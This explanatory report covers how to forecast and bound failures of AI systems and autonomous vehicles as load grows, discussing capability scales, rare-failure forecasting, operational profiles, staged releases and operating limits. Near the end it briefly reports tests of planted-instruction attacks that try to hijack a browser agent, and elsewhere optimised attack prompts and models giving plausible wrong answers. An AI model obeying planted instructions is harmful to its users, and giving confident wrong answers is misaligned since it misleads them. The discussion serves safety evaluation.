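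Many AI failures don't meet these conditions. Test runs usually start from scratch, so nothing carries over from one load to the next and there may be no recovery to measure. A robot that won't enter a gap narrower than 51 cm may drive just as steadily through a 52 cm gap as through a much wider one. A wrong entry in an agent's record may persist instead of fading.

The remote assistants behind a robotaxi fleet fit the theory better. If they can handle ten requests a minute, they clear a backlog of ten in 2.5 minutes when six new requests arrive per minute, and in 20 minutes when 9.5 arrive. An operator could see recovery slow down as a fleet grew over several months. But a sudden surge in requests, as in San Francisco's power cut, could overwhelm the assistants without that warning.

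Testers could similarly plant a small error in a long-running agent's notes, count the steps the agent takes to correct it, and repeat the test at higher loads. Scheffer and colleagues note that such disturbances can be too small to risk causing a collapse.

### Predicting results on untested cases

#### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that uses the demands of a question to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and attention. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with written descriptions of the levels.

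A model's *ability* on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability there is 2.

To make more precise predictions, they trained a statistical model on the ratings and the results of 15 language models. Its average AUROC was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Its predicted probabilities were off by an average of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, respectively. The drop in AUROC on new benchmarks was mainly in the reasoning models.

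ADeLe can't yet show whether performance drops sharply at high demands, because the benchmarks contain too few very hard questions. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. The fitted curves also assume zero success at level 20, and this point carries half the weight in the fit. Much of each curve's shape beyond the tested levels therefore comes from the assumption.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) made similar predictions for coding agents. Predictors fitted on three benchmarks did better than the baseline on a fourth, but fell far short of the study's best-case comparison.

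#### Estimating accuracy without labels

Testers sometimes have data from new conditions but no correct answers to check the system against. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several ways to estimate accuracy without them. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new data. If a camera system is right 90% of the time by day and 60% at night, and half of the new images show night scenes, the estimate is 75%. This assumes that the new night images are no harder than the old ones. Other methods estimate accuracy from the system's confidence scores, after testers use labelled data to check how confidence relates to accuracy.

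These estimates can be fairly close. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), one method's estimates of the error rate were mostly within 10 percentage points of the true rate. But *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that in unfamiliar conditions, confidence may no longer track accuracy, and predictions may agree more even when they are consistently wrong. An accuracy estimate based on confidence could therefore stay high through a collapse, for example if cars treated closed lanes as open with high confidence.

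A developer could record crowded streets and estimate a car's accuracy on the recordings before letting it drive there. This could give a warning, but only for conditions someone has already recorded.

#### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small results, to forecast harmful outputs that may never appear in a test. For each test query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a particular harmful output, and convert it to a score:

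score = −log(−log *p*).

Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The forecast comes from fitting a line to the ten highest scores and extending it. If the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance, the line predicts about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

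The experiment used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the experiment didn't test whether the method works when users behave differently.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse results with real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

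The forecast can be too low when the sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In another experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A random sample of 44 prompts would miss them about 87% of the time, but a set of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time. The researchers therefore trained the model itself to make its worst failures easier to forecast. This training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in that experiment, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts.

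Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70%. This was an easier test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

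These forecasts extrapolate to more queries at the same load, so a forecast for a million ten-message conversations doesn't cover conversations of 200 messages. Testers could repeat the forecast at several lengths, but they would still have to extrapolate to conversations longer than those they tested.

### Which signals have given advance warning

| Signal | Lead | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
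| Activation probes | 137–232 tokens before a loop | No lead on a third model | Advance warning of one kind of failure |
| Accuracy of the agent's record | Median of two steps | Unknown false-alarm rate | Hindsight only |
| Stated confidence | Little before the last step | Agents change direction | Detects failure at the end of a run |
| Disagreement between runs | None within a run | Misses consistent errors | Measures present reliability |
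| Reasoning effort | None established | Can rise or fall before failure | Hindsight only |
| Safety margin | Depends on how fast it shrinks | May measure the wrong limit | Plausible, but no test of a predicted threshold |
| Slower recovery | Over a year in a lake | No warning of sudden shocks | Advance warning in ecology |

ADeLe and the extreme-value method successfully predicted results on data not used to fit them, which is better evidence than a pattern noticed after a collapse. But their errors grew when the new cases were of a different kind, and cases past the point of collapse may also be different in kind. None of these experiments used results from lower loads to predict where an AI system would collapse and then confirmed the prediction. Testers can try this by writing down a predicted threshold before each increase in load and recording how often their predictions are wrong.

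## Testing methods: comparing the tested range with real operating conditions

If a robot fails in crowds of more than ten people during testing, how often it fails in use will depend on how often it meets such crowds. Developers therefore need to measure real operating conditions as well as test the system. They also need to keep the system out of conditions beyond the tested range.

### How rare conditions can cause most failures

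To get the overall failure rate, multiply the share of cases at each load by the failure rate at that load, and add the results:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of cases at load *s*) × (failure rate at load *s*).

Suppose a delivery robot makes 100,000 trips a year:

| People nearby | Share of trips | Failure rate | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 99% | 0.1% | 99 |
| More than 10 | 1% | 90% | 900 |

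Crowded trips are 1% of all trips but cause 90% of the failures. Halving the failure rate in small crowds would prevent only about 50 failures a year, while rerouting half of the crowded trips would prevent about 450. If a stadium opens nearby and the share of crowded trips rises to 3%, annual failures rise from about 1,000 to 2,800, even though the robot hasn't changed. A small test could easily miss the problem, because even 100 random trips may include no crowded ones.

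Reliability engineers call the mix of demands a system faces in use its *operational profile*. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a language model has no single reliability, because people use it for different things. In one test, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on a set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a person's questions were of the first kind, 87% of the answers would be right. With the opposite mix, 59% would be right.

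Counting the failures found in testing can't replace this calculation. Xingyu Zhao recounts a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

Developers can get the operational profile from records of an earlier system, or of people doing the same work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the rate of bad replies to estimate the rate after release. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, according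 to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. It also assumes that people will ask the new model for the same things, but they may well give a more capable model longer and harder tasks.

### Operational design domains and scenario catalogues

Makers of automated vehicles define the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate, called its operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the vehicle to recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light, lane markings and type of road, and to bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches a limit set by the manufacturer.

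Like tests of one condition at a time, a list of separate limits can miss combinations. If the domain allows both rain and darkness, the car may drive in rain at night even if nobody tested the two together. The regulation's list of conditions also leaves out the number of pedestrians and the number of cars that share a remote assistant, though manufacturers can add their own limits.

A scenario catalogue describes sequences of events, such as a car overtaking, cutting in and braking, but not how often they happen. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, propose using customers' cars to measure these frequencies. Software would label each nearby vehicle's actions and fit curves to its movements, and the customer's car would send this summary instead of the full recording. Engineers could then estimate how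 often drivers cut in at a given distance and speed. The researchers had not yet decided how to represent the links between these quantities, which matter because a close cut-in followed by hard braking is far more dangerous than either alone.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed while the software fails to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

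Developers must evaluate known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk, for instance by changing the system or restricting its use. They can't do this for hazards they don't know about, so they need statistical tests to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the number of scenarios in a group doesn't measure the group's risk, which also depends on how often the scenarios occur and how much harm they do. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no numerical targets.

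*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) objects that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much if most of them are rare. Suppose car A has one hazard that causes a failure every million miles, and car B has 1,000 hazards that each cause one every billion miles. Both fail equally often. After 10 million test miles, engineers have probably found car A's hazard and can remove all the risk. They have seen about ten of car B's hazards, and fixing those removes only about 1% of the risk.

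### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how much of the real world is missing from their records. The method, known as Good–Turing estimation, came from Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing. Sort *n* observations into types, and let *f*₁ be the number of types that occurred exactly once. Then

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ *f*₁/*n*.

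We can see why by imagining, for each observation, that it came last. It would have been new if no other observation in the record has the same type. The share of such observations is *f*₁/*n*.

If 40 types of situation each occurred only once in 2,000 recorded trips, about 2% of future trips (40/2,000) will involve a new type. Suppose the robot fails on 0.5% of trips with familiar types. Its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.49%, if it handles every new type, to 2.49%, if it handles none.

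The estimate assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions as future use. Records from summer can't be used to estimate what the system will encounter in snow. Near-copies can make the estimate too low. If a camera photographs one fallen tree 50 times, for example, the tree no longer counts as a type that occurred once. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) describes estimators with about 20% less squared error, but a better formula can't correct for records from the wrong season.

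The answer also depends on how finely testers divide the types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 types by activity, then into 78 by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The finer division put more recordings into types with few examples. In another set of sensor recordings and in hospital records, they estimate that about 95% of real conditions belong to types with fewer than five examples. They based this on the recorded frequencies, which give types that never occurred a probability of zero, rather than on a Good–Turing estimate. With fine enough types, the figure would reach 100% for almost any data, so the match between the two fields means little. Testers should choose the types before counting, based on what is likely to affect performance.

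### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 failure-free trials the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Taking the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 95% chance of failing this test by having at least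 one death, and one ten times as safe would still have a 26% chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

The bound applies only to the mix of loads in the trials. Of 300 random trips by the delivery robot, about three would be crowded. To show that it fails in fewer than 1% of crowds, a tester would need 300 crowded trips without a failure, or about 30,000 random trips. The tester could instead stage the crowds and weight the result by their real frequency, which takes far fewer trips.

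The bound applies only while the system and its use stay the same, because changing either means the old trials tested something different. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, states this assumption in a comment that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's distance, but the company updated its software during those miles. For a language model, a new system prompt, document store or filter can invalidate the bound just as a new model can. Developers can reuse old evidence only if they can show that the change doesn't affect the tested behaviour.

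### Extending the range in steps

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *shadow mode*, in which a new system records what it would have done while the existing one stays in control. Developers can use it to extend the tested range to real loads at little risk, but the new system never faces the results of its own mistakes. If it would have turned left and the existing system turns right, the next camera image comes from the right-hand street. Shadow mode can therefore miss errors that build up over many steps, as they did in the records kept by Song and Cai's agents.

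The next step is usually a *canary* release, in which the new system acts in a small share of cases. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes agents that start with 1% to 5% of traffic while developers watch their success rate, errors and transfers to human staff. Like a test of a single robotaxi, a release this small can't show whether a full release would overload shared staff. If agents transfer 10% of a million daily conversations, staff would receive 1,000 a day during a 1% release and 100,000 a day after a full release.

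Developers can also limit what an agent may do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on users, tools, number of tool calls, data, running time and budget. It warns that restoring the old version doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending a payment. A limit on the number of steps is a direct way to keep load within the tested range. In a 2025 survey of practitioners cited in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, though that figure is probably out of date.

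Anthropic released its browser agent in stages, expanding it to 10,000 subscribers in September 2025 (*Claude in Chrome release notes*) before making it generally available. Companies can restrict it to approved websites. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports tests of attacks that try to hijack the agent with planted instructions. With added safeguards, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Even zero successes in 1,000 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3%, and attackers keep changing their methods.

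California requires companies to test self-driving vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to offer a service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, according to the California DMV. If a car drove that far without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures would still be one every 17,000 miles. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the *safety case* that California also requires, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

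Developers should test each increase in a system's operating limit at the loads it adds. If a developer wants to raise a robot's limit from 10 people to 15, controlled tests should go well beyond 15, because a sharp drop in performance at 16 would leave almost no margin. The developer should use shadow records to check how often crowds exceed 15 and whether they grow slowly enough for the robot to stop in time. The robot should then make supervised trips among 11 to 15 people. If it completes 300 independent trips without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, which may be good enough if a failure means a late parcel, but not if it means an injury.

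The developer should also decide in advance what would cancel the step. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer services, recommends returning an agent to shadow mode when its operating conditions change materially or its unsupported actions increase. Detecting these changes requires monitoring after release, which the first global rules for driverless vehicles now make mandatory, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

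### When a system doesn't notice that it has left its range

An operating limit works only if something detects when the system reaches it. The EU regulation requires vehicles to recognize in advance when they will leave their operating domain, but the same weakness that makes a condition dangerous can also keep a vehicle from detecting it, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

Many detectors look for inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes leaving the training data from leaving the operational design domain. A car can meet conditions that its domain includes but its training data doesn't. Detectors can also miss high density. Each person in a crowd of 30 may resemble people in the training data, so a detector that examines them one at a time would find nothing unusual. Counting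 them would work better, but the count would miss people hidden behind others.

Language models also have trouble recognising their limits. Xingyu Zhao cites a study of older models in which the versions trained to follow instructions were right more often, but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers missed some errors, especially on hard questions. In another study, one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, although a person would hardly think that changing the format meant leaving the tested range.

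Even an imperfect detector, one that stopped the delivery robot before 90% of its crowded trips, would cut failures from about 1,000 a year to 190. If it also stopped the robot on 5% of other trips, it would cause almost 5,000 unnecessary stops. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers automated parking, allows for such false alarms. A car that only seems to have left its domain, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, may continue once the system confirms that it is still inside.

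External limits don't rely on the system's own judgement. A counter can stop an agent after a set number of tool calls. Emergency officials in California can now close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. But these limits only work if somebody measures the load or spots the danger in time.
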